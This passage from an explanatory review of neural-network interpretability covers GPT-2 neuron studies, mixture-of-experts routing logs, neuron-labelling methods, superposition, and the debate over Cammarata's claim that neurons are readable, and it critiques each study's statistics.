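*Darkness Visible*, a preprint by Balogh (2026), goes further and describes what individual neurons do as part of a procedure. It covers the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million weights, and presents 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a readable "routing program". Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most ordinary tokens. The other 20 form an "exception handler" for tokens on which the usual pattern does not hold, and one of them, neuron 2123, indicates when this happens.

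"Routing" is a loose description here, because every token passes through all 3,072 neurons. Tokens differ in whether the neurons' contributions largely cancel or add up to a substantial output.

The best evidence comes from a companion preprint, Balogh (2026), *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, which recorded activations on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Neuron 2123 was active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven consensus neurons was active, and 0.5% of the time when all seven were. Balogh compared this with 1,000 random groups, each made up of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. The widest range in any of these groups was 53.5 percentage points. In an untrained copy of the network, neuron 2123 was active about 78% of the time regardless of the other seven, so training produced a real relationship between these neurons.

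The preprint also reports that neuron 2123 and consensus neuron 2 are 95.7% "mutually exclusive", meaning that both were active on only 4.3% of the tokens where at least one was. This figure is less impressive, because neuron 2123 is active on only 11.3% of tokens and so could not coincide with neuron 2 very often. Two unrelated neurons with the same firing rates would be about 89% exclusive. When exclusivity is averaged across all seven pairs, 220 of the 1,000 random groups score higher than the real one.

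*Darkness Visible* has a similar problem with its main overlap result. Five "core" neurons have pairwise Jaccard similarities of 0.91 to 0.998, which the preprint compares with the 0.90 expected from two independent neurons that are each active 95% of the time. But the core neurons are active on 90% to 100% of exception tokens, and two independent neurons active 99.9% of the time would also give 0.998. If the similarities were calculated only on exception tokens, they may reflect little more than high firing rates.

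The claim that no earlier layer has comparable structure is weaker still. An automated search found a maximum similarity of 0.384 in the earlier layers, far below 0.998. But the same kind of search found only 0.123 in the last layer, missing the known structure there, so it can't establish that other layers have none. The companion preprint also reports a consensus structure in six of the 12 layers, including all of the last five.

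The two preprints also disagree on how often neuron 2123 is active. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports an activation above 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens, while *Darkness Visible* reports 11.3% for the same model and collection of text. At a threshold of 0.1, the figures are 11.3% and 70.9%. The later preprint ignores the sign of the activation, which could explain part of the gap at 0.1 but not the gap at 1.0, because GPT-2's activation function never outputs a value below about −0.17.

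According to both preprints, neuron 2123 indicates the exception state without controlling it. Setting the neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Removing the whole layer's output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where no consensus neuron was active, and by 10.1% where all seven were. Someone watching neuron 2123 on a display could therefore tell when the layer matters most.

The size of a neuron group's output was also a poor guide to its importance. The five core neurons supplied 54% of the output's size on exception tokens, but removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Ten other neurons supplied 23%, and removing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

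Neither preprint reports a replication by another group. Balogh looked for the pattern in layer 11 of the larger GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and did not find it. Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but is near the middle of Medium's 24 layers. *Darkness Visible* predicts that the structure will appear in the last layer of the larger models and lists this as untested. So far, the relationship between neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons is a well-controlled finding about one small model, and the larger claims about how MLP layers work are conjecture.

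### Matching neurons across separately trained networks

A pattern can be stable within one network and absent from another of the same design. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the *seed*, which can affect what each neuron ends up doing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds by calculating the correlation, over 100 million tokens, between the activations of every pair of neurons from different models. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same inputs.

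Correlation avoids two of the problems with Jaccard similarity: it needs no threshold, and a neuron with a constant activation doesn't score highly just for always being on. But correlation also needs a baseline, because GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and the best match for any one of them may correlate highly by chance.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses a random rotation as its baseline, following Gurnee and colleagues. The researchers multiply a layer's activations by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons but largely keeps the layer's information. They count a neuron as universal only if its correlation with a real neuron exceeds the rotated baseline by more than 0.5. This excludes matches that occur only because two layers carry similar information. The researchers apply the test to five GPT-2 Small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training to find when universal neurons emerge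 and whether they last.

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some turn off attention heads, and others make the next token more or less predictable. The other 95% to 99% of neurons are not necessarily random or useless, since two networks can carry the same information in different combinations of neurons. But a neuron's number has no meaning outside its own network. Someone who knows what neuron 2123 does in one copy of GPT-2 Small would have to search for its counterpart in a copy trained from another seed, and there may not be one.

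## Which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses

In the dense models covered so far, whoever draws the display decides which neurons count as active. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does part of this selection itself, because its router sends each token through only a few of the parallel MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A log of the router's selections therefore records exactly which experts ran.

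Such logs show that routing is far from random. But the router's choices are hard to describe in human terms, because a single expert usually handles several unrelated kinds of text.

### How the router chooses

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 32 layers and eight experts in each. The router multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix of router weights W_r to get one score per expert:

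s = W_r h.

It keeps the k highest scores (two in Mixtral) and discards the rest. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights g that add up to one. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs E(h):

MoE output = g₁E₁(h) + … + g_kE_k(h).

If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and e/(e² + e) = 0.27. An expert with a score of 0.99 doesn't run, so it contributes nothing.

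Mixtral has 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for each token. A complete log of the experts used has 64 expert numbers per token, or 19,200 for a 300-token answer. Expert selection involves no randomness, so the same input vector gives the same experts, except when rounding changes the order of nearly tied scores.

### What chance would produce

With eight experts and two chosen, there are 8 × 7/2 = 28 possible pairs. Given one token's pair, 15 of the 28 pairs use only the other six experts. Two random pairs therefore share at least one expert 13 times out of 28, or 46% of the time. They are identical 1 time in 28, or 3.6%. The same calculation for two other open models gives:

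| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Possible sets | Average number shared by two random sets | Chance of sharing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 | 0.5 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 0.5 | 43% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 1 | 68% |

Mixtral chooses one of 28 possible pairs of experts at each of its 32 layers, which gives 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible paths. A log of complete paths may therefore never show the same one twice, but that isn't evidence that the choices are random. Even if each layer used only two of its 28 pairs, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible paths. Comparing the choices at each layer with the chance levels in the table is more informative.

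### Why overall usage looks even

Without some correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers often prevent this by adding a load-balancing penalty for uneven usage. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

penalty = ‖average of softmax(W_r h) over all tokens − 1/E‖²,

where E is the number of experts. The penalty depends only on the average. Suppose that a layer has two experts, and that one takes every noun and the other takes everything else. If half of the tokens are nouns, the average is (½, ½) and the penalty is zero. It is also zero if the router gives both experts equal scores for every token. A bar chart of total usage would be flat in both cases, although the first router's choices are completely predictable.

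Usage can also look even within a single topic. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch may contain only a few topics, so the router has to spread each topic over many experts to balance usage within the batch.

The charts in *DBES* (2026) show near-uniform expert usage across tasks in GLM 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, but clear differences between subjects in Qwen3-30B-A3B. We can't tell from the near-uniform charts whether the individual choices of expert are systematic.

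### What the choices follow

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology and found no obvious pattern. The model used its experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Syntax seemed to matter more than subject. For example, Mixtral always sent indentation in computer code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

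They also counted how often consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. It happened 14% to 15% of the time in the first layer for most kinds of text, and 24% to 28% of the time in layer 15. A single popular expert could raise the rate, but to raise it to 28% it would have to be the first choice for about half of all tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) found that Mixtral uses its experts nearly equally, so popularity can't explain the repeats.

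The same paper introduced OLMoE-1B-7B and found that its experts specialise much more by subject. Random routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert, but one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. In a middle layer, some experts favoured words about family, religious terms or place names. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just processed. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral specialises less because its developers built it from a trained dense model, so its experts all had the same starting point.

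Researchers have disagreed about how much context affects which experts a model uses. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that a given vocabulary item always went to the same expert, whatever the context. Wang and colleagues found otherwise in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When they put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context, the first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but later layers had fewer in common. They attribute the *OpenMoE* result to insufficient training.

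*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the experts used for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.14 in the first layer examined, which the paper presents as proof that routing is "genuinely semantic". But the model has 1,024 experts per layer. If each token used four, two random selections would share an expert less than 2% of the time, so 0.14 is well above chance. The word itself probably still influenced the choice, though this is only one pair of phrases.

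Routing differs between languages in the early and late layers, while the middle layers use many of the same experts for all languages, according to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). Steering other languages towards the middle-layer experts that English often uses improved multilingual performance. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 sent words associated with doubt about its current approach, such as "probably", to a small and consistent set of experts. A token's position may also affect routing, though Bershatsky (2025) describes the evidence as preliminary in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*.

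These findings could have a common cause. The router only multiplies each token's vector h by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores, as Wang and colleagues confirmed in five models. Routing therefore depends on what the vectors represent at each layer, which may be mostly the current word in an early layer and the expected next word in a late one. But tokens with very different vectors sometimes used the same experts, so two matching entries in a log are weak evidence that the model represents the two tokens similarly.

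### One expert, several kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert specializes in a single subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

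If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. Random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so the experts were more coherent than chance but closer to a random collection than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to spices and herbs. The random figure assumes groups of equal size. Unequal groups would lower it, which would make the experts look less coherent.

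Lasy and colleagues argue that it makes sense for one expert to handle subjects such as code and spices, which seldom appear together and so interfere little with each other.

The tokens a router sends to an expert can be partly predictable even if they have no single theme. Lasy and colleagues had a language model predict when the router would choose each expert, based on written descriptions of the experts. On gpt-oss-20b, the predictions had an average F1 score of 0.49. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26, and a list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30.

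Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude more optimistically in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, but half of their test examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. They also wrote and tested the descriptions using the texts on which each expert had the largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues tested theirs on a much wider range of the expert's tokens. Both results could be right if an expert has one prominent task and many smaller ones.

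Other experts are used for almost every subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looks for a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the top choices in more than 80% of subject areas. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of this and related studies, a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. Such a group would make the logs of any two texts look similar.

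Comparing whole answers has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues took 60 different models' solutions to 30 competition problems and compared the experts each solution activated. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems.

The 60% is hard to interpret by itself. The "most-used" experts were the smallest set that covered 80% of the choices. If usage were perfectly even, that set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. Solutions by the same model to the same problem overlapped far more, which is more informative. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing at least as much as the problem does.

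The log also needs to cover the answer, because the experts used for the prompt can be misleading. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts for a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon. When Wang and colleagues removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model's prediction error on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the error rose substantially when the measurement included the answers. A display of the prompt alone would have made those experts look dispensable.

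### Fixed and random routers

A model can do well even if its router groups tokens arbitrarily. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router with a lookup table that permanently assigned each vocabulary item to one expert. They trained models on Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in one layer, and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

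| How the model chose an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model with similar computation per token) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Fixed random assignment of vocabulary items | 23.22 |
| Similar vocabulary items sent to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table beat the learned router, and grouping words by similarity did worse than grouping them at random. But when the model had five MoE layers with 16 experts each, a learned router was slightly ahead (23.00 to 23.21, where lower is better). The random assignment stayed the same throughout training, so each expert could adapt to the words it received. Fixed assignment by position didn't help, presumably because a token's position has little to do with the processing it needs.

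Later tests used routers that take in the token's vector. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) left the router's weights at their random starting values. In one setting, perplexity on web text was 24.59 with the frozen router and 24.98 with a learned one. In another, it was 22.69 with the frozen router and 22.63 with a learned one. According to the paper, the rest of the model can adapt to a frozen router, so experts can still specialise. *Self-Routing* (2026) also found a fixed random projection competitive with a learned router in small language models.

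So neither good performance nor consistent routing is evidence that the router has learned meaningful categories. A log from one of Roller and colleagues' models would show every occurrence of "the" going to the same expert, because a random table assigns the word to that expert.

The router may contribute little even to a pattern that follows grammar or language. A frozen random router also tends to send similar vectors to the same experts, so it can reproduce distinctions that the rest of the network has already made. One could check by applying a random router to a trained model's vectors and seeing how much of the pattern remains. Some of it should disappear, because Wang and colleagues found that trained routers align with the main directions in which the vectors vary, and a random router would not.

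### What a routing log leaves out

The log doesn't show what a chosen expert computes. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output might be close to zero. They therefore measure the length of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream, g‖E(h)‖. As with attention weights, the expert with the smaller routing weight can add the longer vector, even though the log would list it as the second choice.

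The length still doesn't show how the vector affects the next word. Each Mixtral expert is an MLP with 14,336 neurons, as many as an entire MLP layer of Llama-3-8B, and different neurons can be active each time the expert runs. The expert that responds to both C++ code and spices would have the same log entry for either, even if they activated entirely different neurons.

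## Finding out what an active neuron responds to

A recording identifies a neuron only by its layer and number. To relate a bright neuron to the text, a viewer needs a label for it, such as "French words" or "closing brackets". Researchers find labels by collecting the inputs that activate the neuron most, by synthesising an input that activates it even more, or by having a language model write a description and testing that description on new text.

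These methods often give good guesses, but a label that fits a neuron's strongest activations can be wrong about its weaker ones. Researchers also disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning. Published estimates range from 1.7% to about 90%, partly because the studies measured different things.

### Collecting the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activations, and read the passages where they were highest. Researchers have done this for every MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B, using 4 million passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They kept 32 passages for each neuron, and the whole process took about 12 hours on one chip. Some neurons in the early layers responded to a single word or part of a word. One neuron in layer 15 seemed to respond to the idea of removing something to relieve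 a bad situation.

If a neuron is active in 5% of 4 million passages, a reader who is shown the top 32 sees only the strongest of 200,000 examples. The neuron may respond more weakly, but much more often, to something else. While a model answers a question, nearly all the activity on a display will be in this weaker range, where the neuron's label has been tested least. Reading examples from every range of activation would help.

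A neuron's label also depends on the collection of text used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older language model from Google, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons in several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another suggested a different theme for the same neuron. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A label based on educational web pages may therefore be wrong for computer code or casual chat.

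In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a feature of the text, rather than a neuron, and looked for neurons that detect it. They trained simple classifiers that could use only k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier shows how well a single neuron can detect the feature. This can reveal that a neuron's label is only partly right. For instance, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may all be French, even though the neuron is inactive on most French text.

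### Synthesising an input

*Feature visualisation* creates an input instead of searching for one. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. Start with an image of random noise and run it through the network.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat many times, with some smoothing so that the image doesn't turn into speckle.

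An image synthesised to activate a neuron can separate things that always occur together in photographs. If the neuron's top examples all show dogs on grass, the synthesised image may contain fur and no grass. The method is harder to use with language models because a token can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's shade can.

Synthesised images can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisation produced arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled ordinary photographs. This is possible because synthesised images look so unlike photographs that a network can process them by a separate route. Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process the two kinds of image very differently, which matters more in practice because it means a visualisation can mislead even when nobody has tampered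 with the network.

### Descriptions written by a language model

At 32 passages per neuron, labelling Llama-3-8B by hand would mean reading more than 14 million passages. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 MLP neurons:

1. They showed GPT-4 some passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on each token.
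2. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
4. They scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

A description can fit the original passages by coincidence, so it is important to test it on others. In GPT-2 XL, 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that scored above 0.7.

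That threshold is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 2% of tokens and is inactive on the rest. Half of the active tokens are French words and half are closing brackets. Predictions based on the description "French words" would score 0.70, although they miss half of the neuron's activity. Now suppose another neuron is active only on French words, which make up 1% of the tokens, with an activation of 10 on a tenth of them and 1 on the rest. The description "French words" now covers every active token, but predictions that give them all the same strength would score only 0.57.

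A threshold of 0.7 could accept an incomplete description of a neuron that responds to two things and reject an accurate description of a neuron that responds to one. A score may also be low only because GPT-4 failed to spot the pattern.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *monosemantic* neuron, unlike a polysemantic one, activates strongly for only one feature (AISafety.info, *what are polysemantic neurons*). The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info, the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

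The leading explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a model uses two neurons to detect three features: French, computer code and poetry. A later layer could use neuron 1's activation as the score for French, neuron 2's as the score for code, and 0.7 times their sum as the score for poetry.

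| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French score | Code score | Poetry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Code | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Poetry | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9.8 |
| French and code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

If the later layer treats any score above 8 as a detection, its output is correct for the first three rows. It is wrong only when French and code occur together, because it then detects poetry as well. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example in which two neurons represent five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple".

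The mistake does little harm if the features are rare. If French and code each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other, they occur together in one text in 10,000. In larger networks, with thousands of neurons, a very large number of directions can also be nearly at right angles to each other, so any two features interfere only slightly.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, but someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this. Neuron 1's activation reaches 10 for French and only 7 for poetry, so its strongest examples would all contain French.

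However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A model could use two neurons to represent French as activations of (7, 7) and code as (7, −7). Each neuron would respond to both features, but there would be no more features than neurons, and the two directions are at right angles, so they wouldn't interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three such cases. The other two involve features that the model represents non-linearly and combinations that don't break down into separate features.

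Experiments on small artificial networks suggest that one network can contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and neurons that respond to several. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, such networks tend to represent the most common and important features with their own neurons and rarer ones in superposition, where features share neurons.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to early attempts to understand InceptionV1. In response, many researchers stopped studying single neurons and used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across many neurons.

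### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. He had helped establish the view he now rejects by co-authoring the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames.

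The additional examples are good evidence for the V shape, because a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to pool tables and bullet trains. But the V shape may not fully explain the neuron's activations. A stronger test would vary shape and object separately, for example by comparing cats' faces with equally pointed objects that aren't animals or vehicles. If cats consistently produced higher activations, "V shape" would be an incomplete label. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

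He calls this general process *recursive generalisation*. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes his example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

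Another of his examples is a neuron in a large language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mix looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them.

Cammarata attributes some confusing neurons to recursive generalisation and others to poor tools, poor descriptions, or networks that learned badly because of their design or training data. He accepts that superposition can be a cause but thinks it seldom is. The explanation matters because a better label can solve the problem if neurons combine related things, but no single label will be adequate if they combine unrelated things.

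It is hard to decide whether the things a neuron responds to are related. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to things such as red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. The example may show that a seemingly arbitrary list can have a hidden theme, or equally that a resourceful reader can find a theme in almost any list.

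A useful control would be to mix top examples from two unrelated neurons and ask the same judges or language models whether the mixture has one main meaning. If they often said yes, their verdicts on real neurons would be less trustworthy. A neuron's label should also predict new examples, as "V shape" does for bullet trains.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata and an AI-assisted audit produced much higher estimates than the 2023 project. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the new figure for GPT-2 XL, and *I Can See Everything* quotes the figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba.

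| Network | What the researchers counted | What it had to satisfy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | All 307,200 neurons | A written description scores above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (2026) | 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

With a sample of 500, chance alone would shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict well from a description, while the 2026 figure is the share judged to have one main meaning. The imaginary neuron that responds only to French words, with varying strength, would count as readable in 2026 but could fail the 2023 test. Better AI tools presumably explain some of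 the increase too, though the published figures don't show how much.

The figure for Qwen3-32B also uses a different unit, the *pole*, which HeadTopics defines as the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In a SwiGLU model such as Qwen3, the "up" value can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. GPT-2 XL's neurons have practically no negative pole because their activation function hardly goes below zero.

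Counting poles instead of neurons makes neurons look more specialized. A neuron that is positive for French words and negative for cooking terms has two unrelated meanings, but it counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles, and many of those may have a different job at each.

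In the Qwen3-32B audit, about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% had no explanation yet. HeadTopics notes that these shares depend on the thresholds. The essay's wording also leaves room for small offshoots, and *I Can See Everything* reads its central claim as allowing some use of weak activations. So the "main job" of neuron 1 in the superposition example could be French, even though the model also uses it to detect poetry.

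*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* blames this kind of confusion on the word "monosemantic" itself, for which it finds five criteria in current research:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- It has a short description in ordinary language.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- It can't be split into smaller components.

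A unit can meet some of these and fail others. The paper argues that a unit must meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable with a causal role in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, top examples and short descriptions are only evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. To show what causal role the neuron plays, researchers have to change its activation and measure the effect.

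### How other researchers responded

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic.

Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the superposition table shows the same problem. Labelling neuron 1 "French" and neuron 2 "code" would not reveal poetry, because the model detects poetry from moderate activity in both. A display could label every neuron reasonably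 and still leave such combinations unlabelled.

HeadTopics reports a related objection, that understanding individual neurons isn't enough without knowing how they connect to form circuits. Cammarata partly agrees, since he proposes to study the connections too. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him comparing neurons to "control flow", the part of a program that determines which other parts run. It also quotes him saying that what a neuron responds to matters less than what it does to the signals passing through it. None of the three labelling methods measures that effect directly, because they are all based on what activates a neuron and don't use its output weights.

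An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay "as a major moment in scientific history". *I Can See Everything* also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability. Specialists in the field, including Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 project, were much more reserved.

Cammarata's claims are more cautious than some of the praise. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his proposed explanations and more speculative hopes. He says it is "highly speculative" that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. He says he found similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3, but has left the details to a companion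 paper. The essay has not been peer reviewed.

The new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is the best-supported part of the argument because other researchers can check it on a public model with new images. The percentages for language models are harder to assess without the full criteria and examples. They make it plausible that many neurons have a recognisable main meaning, but they don't show that the label explains all of a neuron's activity.

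### Experiments on specialised and mixed neurons

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to avoid the problem of judging meanings. The data came in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for calculating the answer from the input. They trained small networks, each with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, without labeling which cluster an input belonged to.

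They called a neuron *specialised* if its weights pointed almost entirely towards the features that mattered for one cluster. They then measured the share of the neuron's squared activations that came from that cluster, which would be 4% if the neuron responded equally to all 25 clusters. They counted a specialised neuron as monosemantic if the share exceeded half.

| Activation function | Neurons that mattered for the output | Specialised, as a share of those | Monosemantic, as a share of the specialised |
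|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

Neurons with randomly oriented weights practically never counted as specialised, so training must have produced the specialisation. About 41% of the neurons that mattered in the SwiGLU network were both specialised and monosemantic, compared with 10% in the ReLU network (these figures are the product of the last two columns). The activation function therefore strongly affects how readable neurons are, which is another reason to be careful when comparing GPT-2 XL with Qwen3-32B.

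In the GELU network, weights pointing to one cluster didn't guarantee that a neuron had a single meaning. More than three-quarters of the important neurons were specialised, but fewer than half of those were monosemantic, because many were also active on other clusters.

These networks had thousands of neurons for only 25 clusters, so superposition was largely unnecessary. The experiment shows that single-purpose neurons can emerge without anyone designing them in, but not how common they are in a language model, which may have far more features than neurons.

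In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split mixed neurons into parts. A neuron's value before the nonlinear function is a sum of contributions from the previous layer. For each of the neuron's strongest examples, they calculate these contributions by multiplying the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron. They group examples with similar contributions and take each group to represent one concept. They then divide the neuron's input weights between subunits, one for each group.

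Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins, and its input weights are 3 from a unit for fur, 2 from a unit for strings, and 1 from a unit that responds to both. Splitting the neuron gives one subunit the weights (3, 0, 0.5) and the other (0, 2, 0.5). For a picture of a dog with upstream activations of (2, 0, 1), the subunits give 6.5 and 0.5. These add up to 7, exactly the original neuron's output, so the split doesn't change the network's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, reconstruct activations only approximately.

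In DINOv2, a large image model, splitting the units raised a score for how similar each unit's top examples are from 36.2 to 64.9. A stricter score, which measures how well a one-concept label predicts activations on all the test images, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The sparse autoencoder with the highest similarity score reached 56.9 but lowered accuracy to 82.9%.

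The method has drawbacks for displaying activations. Because it splits each neuron separately, several subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept. The subunits are also rarely inactive and can be negative, so the display would be crowded. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture whether a unit represents a single concept.

The splitting also can't settle the argument about the cat-and-car neuron. DUNE assumes that different concepts reach a neuron through different units in the previous layer. But a V-shape detector might also receive its input from one set of units when the picture shows a cat and from another when it shows a car. DUNE could then separate cats from cars even if the rest of the network processes both as the same shape.

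## Displaying learned features and word predictions instead of neurons

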